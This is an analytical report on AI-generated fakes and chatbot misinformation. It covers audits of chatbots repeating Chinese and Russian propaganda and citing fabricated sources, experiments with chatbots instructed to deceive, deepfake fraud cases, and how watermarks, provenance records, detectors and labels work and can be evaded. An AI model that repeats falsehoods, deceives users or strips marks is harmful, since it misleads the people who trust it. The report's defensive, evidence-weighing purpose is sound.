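In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) tested how much weight people give to such verdicts. A thousand participants each rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines and how willing they would be to share them. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, some saw a media-bias label from the news service GroundNews, some saw that label reversed, and the rest saw neither. The researchers also varied the numbers of likes, shares and comments, which had no significant effect.

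The title overstates the result. The GroundNews label raised perceived accuracy the most on average, with ChatGPT close behind. ChatGPT ranked first on willingness to share, and it influenced liberals, moderates and conservatives about equally, while conservatives gave the GroundNews label less weight. But participants had to judge accuracy, which a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate" addresses and a label about political bias doesn't, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether people trust AI more than institutions. Every kind of label made headlines seem more accurate, apparently including the reversed ones, so part of the effect may come from having any label.

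People rated headlines highest when ChatGPT called them accurate and lowest when it called them inaccurate. If that holds outside the experiment, a chatbot that wrongly called a fake accurate would make it more believable to people of every party, which few politicians could do.

### How often chatbots repeat falsehoods

NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), it found that 10 of them repeated the claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at just over 28 percent in January 2026. Because the claims change from one audit to the next, these figures are only a rough guide to the trend.

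Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. The chatbots repeated them in 24 percent of answers in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but when asked in Mandarin it said yes and cited Chinese state media.

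Each chatbot gave only 20 answers to ordinary questions in each language, so Meta AI's error rates of 10 percent in English and 25 percent in Mandarin represent two and five wrong answers. The audit also covered Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2, which their makers had already replaced. Half of the ordinary questions assumed that the false claim was true, so the results don't measure how often chatbots mislead people who ask about something else.

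Broader tests also find many errors. The EBU (2025), an alliance of public broadcasters, found major accuracy problems in 20 percent of AI assistants' answers about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. But some errors, such as a wrong date, are not falsehoods that anybody set out to spread.

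Whether chatbots expose people to more falsehoods depends on what people would otherwise use. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots left a falsehood unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7 percent), while the search engines' first pages did so in 18 of 120 cases (15 percent). The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see fewer unchallenged falsehoods, though those who rely on the summaries may see more.

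Chatbots seem weakest where reliable coverage is scarce. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of the rest. A fake about an hour-old event is in the second group, as is a rumour about one town's water plant.

### A new kind of intermediary

A chatbot is not a person, an outlet or an institution, so under a strict definition its falsehoods count against the claim. In practice it passes falsehoods on to people who trust it, as the radio host does. The Taiwanese petition came from a propaganda effort, and the chatbot presented it as the answer to a question. According to Lin and Blachez, a 2026 study in *Nature* described the effect of Chinese state content in AI training data as "effectively laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective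 text".

In another example from the NPR test, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, and it attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such story. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. The claim relied first on the magazine's credibility and then, when the chatbot repeated it, on the chatbot's.

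The evidence on chatbots therefore extends the idea of a trusted intermediary more than it refutes it. But including chatbots makes the idea less informative, just as including relatives does. It also changes who can act. An editor can check a picture before running it, and a politician can delete a post, but with a chatbot the equivalent decisions belong mainly to the company that trains it and chooses its sources. The contrast between GPT-5.2 and the other models in the conspiracy experiments shows how much those decisions matter.

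The persuasion experiments fit the claim less easily. A chatbot instructed to deceive is more like the maker of a falsehood than an intermediary who passes one on. Users' trust in AI makes it more persuasive, but much of its effect comes from its arguments.

### Imitating a trusted person

Fraudsters often imitate somebody the victim trusts, such as a chief executive, a doctor, a government official or a grandchild. The real person plays no part and may never hear of it. In the best-known case, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in early 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee had suspected the written request was a scam, but the call removed the doubt.

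Realism clearly mattered here, because the same request had failed to convince as text. The identity of the person imitated also mattered, since a flawless video of a stranger asking for $25 million would have achieved nothing. The two explanations work together, because the person's authority determines how much a fraudster can ask for and realism determines whether the fraudster can use that authority. The Russian experiment in which a cloned doctor persuaded listeners better than a cloned actress and the fake Biden call in New Hampshire also suggest this.

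Private fraud also avoids the scrutiny that exposed the picture of the rescued airman. The victim of a fraudulent call has a few minutes to judge it, usually alone and under pressure.

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* mentions fraudsters' use of voice clones and of videos that show public figures or loved ones. The FBI's total also covers fake profiles and identity documents, so it doesn't measure impersonation alone. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) lists companies, hospitals and banks among the alleged victims of faked chief executives.

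These losses are large, but AI-related complaints accounted for only about 4 percent of the money Americans reported losing to online crime that year. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports a similarly small share for investment scams, where the FBI linked $632 million of $8.6 billion to AI. Most fraudsters apparently did not use it. The true share may be much higher, as the FBI acknowledges, because victims who didn't realise a voice was synthetic would not have mentioned AI.

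Fraud can also be profitable when hardly anyone believes it. If a gang makes 10,000 calls with cloned voices and one person in 1,000 pays the average reported loss, the gang takes $400,000 from ten people. A politician who shared a fake that only ten people believed would do almost no harm.

### Inventing someone to trust

A forger can also invent a person for victims to trust. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. The scam began with a text message from a stranger who said she had added the wrong number. Victims later saw her AI-generated face on video calls, and she recommended investing in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Police said the ring took more than $46 million. Nobody imitated a real person or shared anything in public, and the victims had met the woman they trusted through the fraud.

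A synthetic influencer would apply the same method to an audience. The operator gives an invented person a face, a home town and opinions, and posts pictures and comments for months before adding a falsehood. By then its followers trust the persona to pass on information, as listeners trust the radio host. But the persona has no reputation outside the account, so an operator who is caught spreading a fake can drop it and start another, while a broadcaster may lose a career.

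A large following would not prove that a persona had this kind of influence. Some followers may be bots, some may know the person is synthetic and follow for entertainment, and others may already agree with the persona. Researchers could test for this influence by comparing the persona with an unknown account and by telling some followers that the person doesn't exist. The influence might survive that disclosure, since an openly artificial speaker persuaded people in the conspiracy experiments.

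Invented news outlets work in a similar way, and even those with few loyal readers can reach people through a chatbot that many trust. In the petition test, Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees, according to the French government's agency for monitoring foreign interference. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about American elections. Of these, 48.2 percent cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Partisan sites don't necessarily publish falsehoods, and the audit didn't measure whether readers believed what they read.

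### Which harms need a trusted sharer

| Harm | Does it need a trusted sharer? | What else can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Panic over an invented event | Not strictly, but a sharer makes it far likelier | A platform's recommendations |
| Voters misled by a cloned candidate | No | The candidate's own authority, a realistic copy and a list of telephone numbers |
| Money lost to an imitated boss or relative | No | The imitated person's authority and a realistic copy |
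| Money lost to an invented friend | No | Long private contact |
| A false belief from a chatbot | No human one | Trust in AI and a large volume of claims |
| A politician's damaged reputation | No, though a sharer adds reach | An ugly impression that remains even when viewers doubt the video |
| Sexual humiliation or blackmail | No | The image itself |
| Authentic evidence dismissed as fake | It needs a credible denier | Public awareness that convincing fakes exist |

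Counting the rows would be misleading because the harms differ in size and nobody has measured them in the same units. The FBI can add up stolen money, but no similar total exists for panics or for votes cast because of a false report.

The rows suggest that a trusted sharer matters most when many people have to believe the same thing at about the same time, as in a run on bottled water or a rumour on the eve of an election. Fraud and blackmail need only one victim, whom the perpetrator can reach directly. Chatbots could become an exception, because a company or government that steered a popular one could give millions of people the same false answer on the same day without anybody sharing a post.

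## Acting on how fakes are made and marked

Measures applied to an AI tool, or to a file when the tool creates it, might prevent some harms that don't depend on a trusted sharer, such as fraud with a cloned voice. They could also help with fakes that spread through trusted people, but only if those people check what they share or somebody checks it for them.

### Refusing to make a fake

When a model runs on an AI company's own servers, the company can refuse a request without anyone else's help. The crisis-video test by Liang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often companies refuse. The team sent the opening frames of 1,830 real clips to each of five commercial services and got back 8,736 videos from 9,150 requests. They attribute the missing videos to the services' safety filters, which therefore blocked fewer than 5 percent of requests.

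The filters had little basis for refusing the requests, since a film-maker might well have sent the same ones. A clip of workers pouring liquid from a drum becomes a falsehood only when someone adds the name of a town. Refusal is therefore much better suited to content that is harmful in itself, such as a nude image of a real person, than to footage that misleads because of its caption.

Refusals may still push forgers towards free models, which anyone can run without a filter. If those models make cruder fakes, editors will pass fewer of them on. But viewers could hardly distinguish real footage from the best clips made with LTX 2.3, a free model, so this benefit may already be shrinking.

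### Hidden marks

A *watermark* is a signal that an AI company hides in what its model produces. For pictures and video, the company typically trains two programs together. One adds a pattern across the whole image by changing the colours of the pixels by amounts too small to see. The other learns to recognise the pattern, even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. Google DeepMind's version is called SynthID, and OpenAI now uses it too.

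A mark in text has to lie in the choice of words, since there are no pixels to alter. A language model usually has several reasonable candidates for the next word. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two at each step, in a way that looks random, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the words that came from the favoured halves. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, give or take 7, and would reach 130 by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

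The method needs a long text. A 20-word caption with 13 favoured words has the same proportion, but that would happen by chance about one time in eight. Watermarks can therefore identify a long AI-written article much more reliably than a tweet. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models, and that experts reject claims that marking makes the writing worse.

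Heavy cropping and compression can destroy a watermark by accident. Someone who wants to remove one can have a second AI model redraw the picture slightly or paraphrase the text. The simplest option for a forger is to use a tool that adds no watermark. Anyone who runs a free model on their own computer can usually delete the step that adds it, so a watermarking scheme depends on nearly every maker of good models taking part.

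Someone who learned to add the pattern to an authentic recording could also make it look synthetic. A politician caught on that recording would then have apparent technical proof that it was fake.

### Signed file histories

A *provenance record* is a signed history attached to a file. The best-known standard, Content Credentials, works roughly like this:

1. A camera or program writes a statement about the file, such as which device made it, when, and whether AI was involved.
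2. It calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
3. It signs the statement and the fingerprint with a secret key.
4. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed entry.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and uses a matching public key to check the signature.

If somebody alters a picture without recording the change, its fingerprint won't match the one in its signed history. The signature shows who vouches for that history, but not that the scene is what it seems. For example, a signed photograph of a screen showing a fake has a valid history.

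These records are much easier to lose than watermarks. A screenshot makes a new file without the history, and many platforms and messaging apps discard attached data when they shrink an upload. Most authentic pictures still have no signed history either, so an editor can infer almost nothing from its absence.

Signed histories would help most between organisations that already deal with each other. The German outlets that ran AI-generated war pictures from the agency SalamPix took the agency's word. If they had required a signed original from the photographer's camera, a fabricator would have had to defeat the camera's signing system as well as deceive the agency. A signed history would also expose an old photograph with a false caption, because it records when the picture was taken. A watermark can't help in that case because no AI was involved.

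### Checking before sharing

On 30 September 2026 an X account posted a video of an officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete barrier on a highway. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) describes how the fact-checking site tested it. Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, rated a nine-second clip 92.7 percent likely to be AI-generated. The site then uploaded a single still to OpenAI Verify, which checks for SynthID marks in material made with OpenAI's models, and the tool found one. The mark had evidently survived both the posting on X and the extraction of a single frame.

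Any newsroom could run the same check before broadcasting a clip. But Lead Stories quotes a notice in which Google says its Gemini assistant can recognise only content made with Google's own tools, even though other companies have started to use SynthID. An editor therefore has to try each company's checker, and some models have none.

Finding an AI mark is strong evidence that AI made the item, but not that the story is false, since the rescue in the fake picture of the American airman did happen. Finding no mark is much weaker evidence that an item is real. If an editor receives 100 pictures, 20 of them fake, and the checkers find a mark in half of the fakes, then 80 real pictures and 10 fakes pass, so one in nine of the pictures that pass is fake. An editor who takes a pass as proof that a picture is real could end up less careful than one with no checker.

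The worked example of expected believers shows how much a watermark's effect depends on whether intermediaries check for it. In it, intermediaries share the realistic fake 40 percent of the time, and 249,000 people believe it on average. Suppose that 30 of those 40 points come from intermediaries who think it is real, and 10 from those who don't care whether it is. If a checker can find a mark in 60 percent of fakes and half of the deceived intermediaries use the checker, the sharing rate falls to 31 percent and the number of believers to about 196,000. If all of them use it, the rate falls to 22 percent and the number of believers to about 144,000, which doubles the reduction with the same watermark.

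### Automatic detectors

Detectors look for traces that AI models leave by accident, so they need no cooperation from the forger or the company that made the tool. They would be the ideal measure if they worked reliably, but the crisis-video test, published in August 2026, suggests that current detectors don't.

Liang and colleagues first tested seven detectors from earlier research. They scored each by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, where 50 percent is no better than guessing. The seven had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 percent in earlier published tests, but on the crisis clips their average ranged from 43.9 to 57.3 percent, depending on which video model had made the fakes. When set to flag no more than 5 percent of real clips, the detectors caught between 2.8 and 7.5 percent of the fakes, so a flag was almost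 no evidence that a clip was fake.

General-purpose AI models did somewhat better at judging the clips. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right about 63 percent of the time on an even mix of real and fake clips. GPT-5.5 labeled nearly every clip real and caught fewer than 5 percent of the fakes.

Skyra, a system trained specifically to spot AI video, shows how misleading a good score can be. One version caught 33.8 percent of the fakes from the model Wan2.2 when their lengths varied, but 96.4 percent when they all lasted about five seconds. Its training data apparently contained many fakes of that length. When researchers replaced the timestamps given to Skyra with frame numbers, leaving the pictures unchanged, its average accuracy fell from about 69 percent to 54 percent, close to chance.

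How a forger makes a clip also affects whether detectors catch it. Liang's team used Wan2.2 to generate the same scenes in three ways, then tested the clips with five configurations of detectors trained for AI video. On average, these caught 70.5 percent of the clips made from a written description, 42.7 percent of those that also started from a real photograph, and 28.3 percent of those that started and ended with real photographs. The seven older detectors instead did worst on clips made from text alone, which they tended to rate as less suspicious than real footage.

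The team imitated what happens to a video as people share it by re-encoding the clips, halving their resolution, cutting the frame rate and adding an invented news badge. These changes reduced the average share of fakes caught by detectors trained for AI video from 46.0 percent to 1.4 percent. Adding only the badge to the re-encoded clips reduced it from 29.9 percent to 14.0 percent without changing the scene. Similarly, British WhatsApp users found false messages slightly more believable under a borrowed BBC logo.

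People can't reliably tell AI clips from real ones. Twenty reviewers called 33.9 percent of the AI clips real and 22.8 percent of the real clips AI-generated. A newsroom whose staff made the same errors and rejected everything they thought was fake would lose more than a fifth of its authentic crisis footage. Gemini was also least useful where the reviewers most needed help, catching only 30 to 34 percent of the 633 fakes that had fooled five reviewers in a row.

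The test did not include commercial services such as Hive, which may do better, and its detectors did not analyze audio. But if fakes reach people mainly through trusted intermediaries, timing is a serious problem for any detector. A platform receives the first upload, when traces of how the fake was made are most intact, while a radio host or picture editor usually receives a copy that has already passed through several apps.

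### Labels that viewers can see

A visible label identifies content as AI-generated. It works only if someone knows that AI made the content, attaches the label and keeps it attached, and if viewers then discount what they see. Experiments have mostly tested whether viewers discount labeled content.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people in total. In two of them, American participants watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admit taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. The researchers made two versions of each confession from the same script, a real one with an actor and a deepfake. Some participants first read that someone had identified the video as a deepfake, and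 in the second experiment others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake (second experiment) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording (second experiment) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
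| Influencer, deepfake (third experiment) | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real recording (third experiment) | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

In the second experiment, another group saw the official's video with slot-machine noise covering the confession, and 10.4 percent of them thought him guilty because of the video. With that group as the baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Disbelief in the warning may explain some of the remaining effect, but not all of it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

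The participants knew nothing about the fictional official beyond a short introduction and the video. They may have treated the confession as part of the plot, as film audiences do, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept they can't rule this out. People have other information about a real politician, so a warning might work better. A deepfake can also show something that really happened, so a warning about the video doesn't prove the accused innocent. But the sensible answer would then be "impossible to say", the midpoint of the scale, and the average rating was above it.

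Attaching warnings widely could lead people to discount real recordings. A false warning cut the share of people who relied on the official's real confession from 89.7 percent to 65.8 percent. The general reminder also made participants less sure of his guilt, even though it did not make them think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general reminders for this reason.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people, which also found that a specific warning reduced the influence of a deepfaked witness without removing it. Judgements of guilt depended more on whether the voiceover introduced the witness as a respected doctor or a convicted fraudster than on the warning. Even combining the warning with the fraudster introduction only halved the video's effect. The researchers add that their warning stayed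 on screen alone for at least five seconds, which gives it a much better chance of working than a small tag in a feed.

### Labels on text

Labels seem to do even less for written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

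The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, and given the margin of error, it is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about 1.7 points. It did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so these results are not explained by people overlooking it.

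The finding is weaker evidence about fakes than it seems. The researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors, and a reader has no obvious reason to reject a sound argument just because a machine wrote it, whereas a video of a crime is evidence only if a camera recorded it. Labeling the source an "expert" model may also have added prestige.

In an experiment published in 2026, labelling posts as AI-generated made the false ones more believable. Researchers showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red label stating that a system had detected AI-generated content. The label lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones.

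The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, which helps a claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a careful explanation. A simpler possibility is that the label just made participants less sure. The researchers had picked accurate posts that people rated as credible and false posts rated as not credible, so if participants became less sure, their ratings would have moved towards the middle in both cases. Readers would still find it harder to tell the two kinds of post apart. The Chinese audience may also trust AI more than audiences elsewhere, and the posts didn't name an author for readers to go by.

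Trusted institutions have reasons both for and against labelling AI use in what they publish. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 people, disclosing AI use at the start made a message less credible and cut what people learned from it by 17 percent, but it did not damage the institution's reputation. When people discovered the AI use afterwards, they trusted the source substantially less. An institution that discloses therefore accepts a small, certain loss of credibility and learning to avoid a possible large loss of trust, but one that expects nobody to find out has an incentive to say nothing.

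A label also has to stay on a fake when a trusted person passes it on. The Sudanese recording of Hemedti began with a declaration that it was synthetic, but others then shared it as authentic. In the worked example, a label that stayed on every copy and halved belief would reduce the expected believers from 249,000 to about 125,000, slightly fewer than the 132,000 left by halving intermediaries' take-up. But the people whose sharing causes the problem also decide whether the label stays, so much of that benefit depends on them.

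### The law in late 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, *providers*, which offer AI systems, must mark the systems' output in a form that software can read. *Deployers*, which use such systems professionally, must tell people when they publish a deepfake or certain AI-written text about matters of public interest. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reported that both groups would have binding duties from 2 August 2026.

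The EU delayed other parts of the act, which has caused some confusion. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The only extension to those duties was for generative systems already on the market before 2 August, whose providers had until 2 December to begin marking content. The law firm Cobalt adds that nobody has to mark content already circulating before August.

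That extension has now expired. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the same day, a ban took effect on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, a harm that doesn't depend on a trusted person sharing the images. Fines under that ban are up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

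Enforcement is only beginning. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that Poland's enforcement office opened on 28 October and that the EU is still writing common technical standards for marking. In the meantime, companies can follow a voluntary code that the European Commission published in June. The Commission promises in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* that regulators will focus on whether signatories keep to the code.

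The duties do not cover trusted intermediaries who only repost a fake, even though the claim is that their sharing makes it credible. The act does not count private, non-professional use as deployment, and someone who reposts another person's fake has not used an AI system. If a European governor had reposted the picture of the rescued airman, the marking rules would have applied to the company whose model made it, not to the governor.

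China's rules go further, covering platforms and users as well as providers. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to add a visible label to most AI-generated content that might mislead people, and a hidden one to the file's data. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers that the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare synthetic content that they post, and the rules forbid removing or forging labels. A provider may supply a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. The rules cover far more than deceptive content, so they give the authorities a good deal of information about who makes what.

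More than half of US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Most either require a disclosure or ban deceptive ones for a period before the vote. California's laws became the main test in court. In July 2024 Elon Musk reposted a parody advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own candidacy, without the notice that its maker, Christopher Kohls, had put on it. California then passed two such laws, and Kohls sued.

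In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both laws. He found that the one restricting deceptive election content in the months around a vote violated the constitutional protection of free speech. He found that the other, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. In January 2025 another judge refused to block a similar law in Minnesota on procedural grounds. She held that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that a legislator who had joined the suit had waited too long. Neither ruling binds courts in other states.

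American courts are therefore likely to be most hostile to laws that restrict political fakes by their content. Requiring AI companies to add an invisible mark restricts much less speech, and such a law may be more likely to survive in court, though the California cases did not test one.

### The case for starting at the source

Supporters of acting when a fake is made can argue that it is faster than checking the fake after it is posted. The airman's picture had drawn hundreds of thousands of views before anyone flagged it, and Lead Stories published its check of the bear video six days after the post appeared. A watermark is present from the moment a model makes the picture, so if a platform looked for it at upload, even the first viewer could see a warning.

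These measures also don't depend on sharers' goodwill. Telling Jaipur Dialogues that a video is false achieves little if its managers promise to amplify useful falsehoods anyway. But they can't easily stop followers, rival outlets or the platform from finding a mark in the copy they post. The few dozen companies that make leading models are also easier to regulate than millions of people with an audience.

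If realism helps a fake mainly by convincing editors who want to be accurate, a reliable mark would remove much of that advantage even if no viewer noticed a label.

All three arguments weaken if serious forgers avoid marked tools. A state propaganda office can run its own model, and anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph. The effect would then be greatest on careless or casual makers, who may account for many popular fakes but perhaps not the most harmful ones. Investigators traced both the bear video and the airman's picture to OpenAI's tools, which suggests that some people whose fakes spread widely don't try to hide the source. But fakes from marked tools are also the easiest to trace, so these cases can't show how many forgers have already switched to unmarked ones.

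## Acting on the people and outlets that pass fakes on

A forger who avoids tools that mark their output still needs someone to spread the fake to a large audience. Measures aimed at that person work whatever tool the forger used, so they also cover old photographs with false captions and clips from video games. The right measure depends on the person's motives. An editor who believes a fake needs a way to check it. An account that promises to amplify useful falsehoods will stop only if it faces consequences for sharing them, and a party that makes its own fakes will approve them in any check it runs itself. If nothing stops the sharer, the remaining option is to change what the audience believes.

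### Checking an item before passing it on

Editors and politicians' staff can't reliably spot a good fake by looking at it, so they have to ask where it came from. A newsroom could take these steps before it uses a picture or clip from outside:

1. Write down the claim separately from the item. For the water-plant video, that might be "workers at the plant poured a liquid into the supply on Tuesday night". The other steps test that sentence.
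2. Search for earlier copies. An image search often finds the original of an old photograph, and sometimes a fact-check as well.
3. Contact whoever recorded the item, not whoever posted it. Ask for the original file, the moments before and after, and where the person was standing. An agency's credit replaces this step only if the agency holds the originals.
4. Compare the place and time with maps, weather records and other people's footage.
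5. Confirm the event without the item. Ring the plant on a number the newsroom already has, because a forger who can fake a video can also fake a spokesman's voice.
6. Run the available AI checkers, but don't treat a pass as proof that the item is real.
7. Ask a colleague who isn't working on the story to decide whether to run the item, hold it or report the event without it, and keep a note of the reason.
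8. If the item turns out to be fake, correct it everywhere it ran, as prominently as it first appeared.

A politician's office may have no picture desk, only one assistant with a phone, so it needs a shorter set of checks. The assistant could ask whether the organization that would have taken the picture has released it, get a second person to approve any repost, and keep a list of known fakes. The first check would have stopped the picture of the rescued American airman, and the list might have kept it out of a congressman's newsletter a few days later.

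Steps 2 to 5 don't require anyone to judge how real the item looks. A flawless video of the water plant fails at step 5 just as a crude one does, so the procedure should hold up better than detectors as fakes improve. Its weak point is corroboration, because a forger can generate the same scene from a second angle and set up a fake local news site to report it. An editor therefore has to ask how each source got its information before counting it as independent.

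The evidence for this procedure comes from fakes that got past newsrooms and were later caught. Tracing these failures shows which step would have stopped each one, but not how many fakes would still get past a newsroom that took every step.

The procedure also takes time. If a station receives 100 striking clips a week and a full check takes two hours, checking them all would take 200 hours, or about five full-time staff. Few stations could afford that, so most would have to reserve the full check for clips that might make people act, such as one about poisoned water, and do only the first two steps for the rest.

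An editor who rejects everything that looks suspicious will also withhold some authentic footage. An outlet can reduce the loss to true news by reporting the event while holding back the footage.

Newsrooms also need a reason to verify material. Graves, Nyhan and Reifler tested two reasons on American political reporters in *Understanding innovations in journalistic practice*. Messages about the prestige of fact-checking and its place in journalistic values led to more fact-checking coverage, while messages about audience demand were somewhat less successful. The reporters were checking politicians' claims, not pictures, but the result suggests that editors may encourage more verification by treating it as a mark of good work than by quoting audience surveys.

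### Deciding whether to cover a fake

A newsroom that recognises a fake still has to decide whether to tell its audience about it. A correction reaches some of the people who believed the fake, but it also introduces the fake to people who had never heard of it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 15 percent of the people who saw a fake believe it. A broadcaster with a million viewers reaches three in ten of those believers, and its correction persuades half of those it reaches that the fake is false. But one in 500 viewers half listens and comes away believing the fake, which adds 2,000 believers. If 10,000 people had seen the fake, the correction removes only 225 believers, far fewer than it adds. If 2 million had seen it, the correction removes 45,000. The two effects balance when about 89,000 people have seen the fake.

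The result depends heavily on how the broadcaster covers the fake. If the programme plays the whole clip before saying that it is fake, perhaps one viewer in 50 ends up believing it, and the balance moves to about 890,000. It is therefore safer to start with what is true and show only a single frame with the word "fake" across it. Replaying a clip can also hurt the person it shows even if viewers know it is fake, as the Pelosi deepfake did.

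View counts alone shouldn't settle the matter, since a fake that few people have seen can still come up in parliament, as a video of a British MP defecting did. A warning about a cloned voice can be worthwhile after a single call, because the next victim will hear a different recording of the same trick. When a governor shares a fake, the public has an interest in knowing that he did, even if most people missed it.

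A rule against covering fakes gives editors a good deal of power. A party whose fakes make the news will notice that a rival's did not, and an editor who wrongly dismisses an authentic recording has the same effect as a politician who calls real evidence fake. Outlets can limit both problems by publishing their criteria in advance and, once the story has died down, listing the fakes they chose not to cover. Recordings of uncertain origin need a separate rule that the outlet keeps investigating instead of dropping the story.

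### Warning politicians that fact-checkers are watching

Someone who doesn't care whether a post is true might care about getting caught. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested this on 1,169 legislators in nine American states before the November 2012 election. Between August and October, they sent about a third of the legislators three letters. Each letter reminded the legislator that the fact-checker PolitiFact had a local branch, described what a bad rating could do to a career, and enclosed two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". Another third received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the rest received nothing. The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them.

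| Between 24 August and election day | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warnings roughly halved legislators' chance of being publicly criticized. Warned legislators did not get less news coverage or put less on their websites, so they don't seem to have avoided criticism by saying less.

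The evidence is thin, however, because only 27 legislators drew criticism. The gap would have halved if three more warned legislators had drawn criticism. Nyhan and Reifler also used one-sided tests, which count only a fall in criticism as evidence. On the usual two-sided test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5.6 percent of the time, just above the conventional limit of 5 percent. An experiment would need about 1,400 legislators in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the same difference on that test.

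The experiment also counted criticism of legislators' claims, not how many of those claims were false. Legislators may have responded by making vaguer claims that nobody could check, a possibility Nyhan and Reifler raise. The experiment did not involve other people's pictures, which politicians may feel less responsible for than their own words.

Nyhan and Reifler chose state legislators partly because the press rarely covers them, so one bad story makes up a large share of their coverage. A president who gets bad ratings every week has less to fear from another. The threat of a bad rating may therefore work best on politicians with small audiences, who are least relevant to the claim that trusted figures cause most of the harm.

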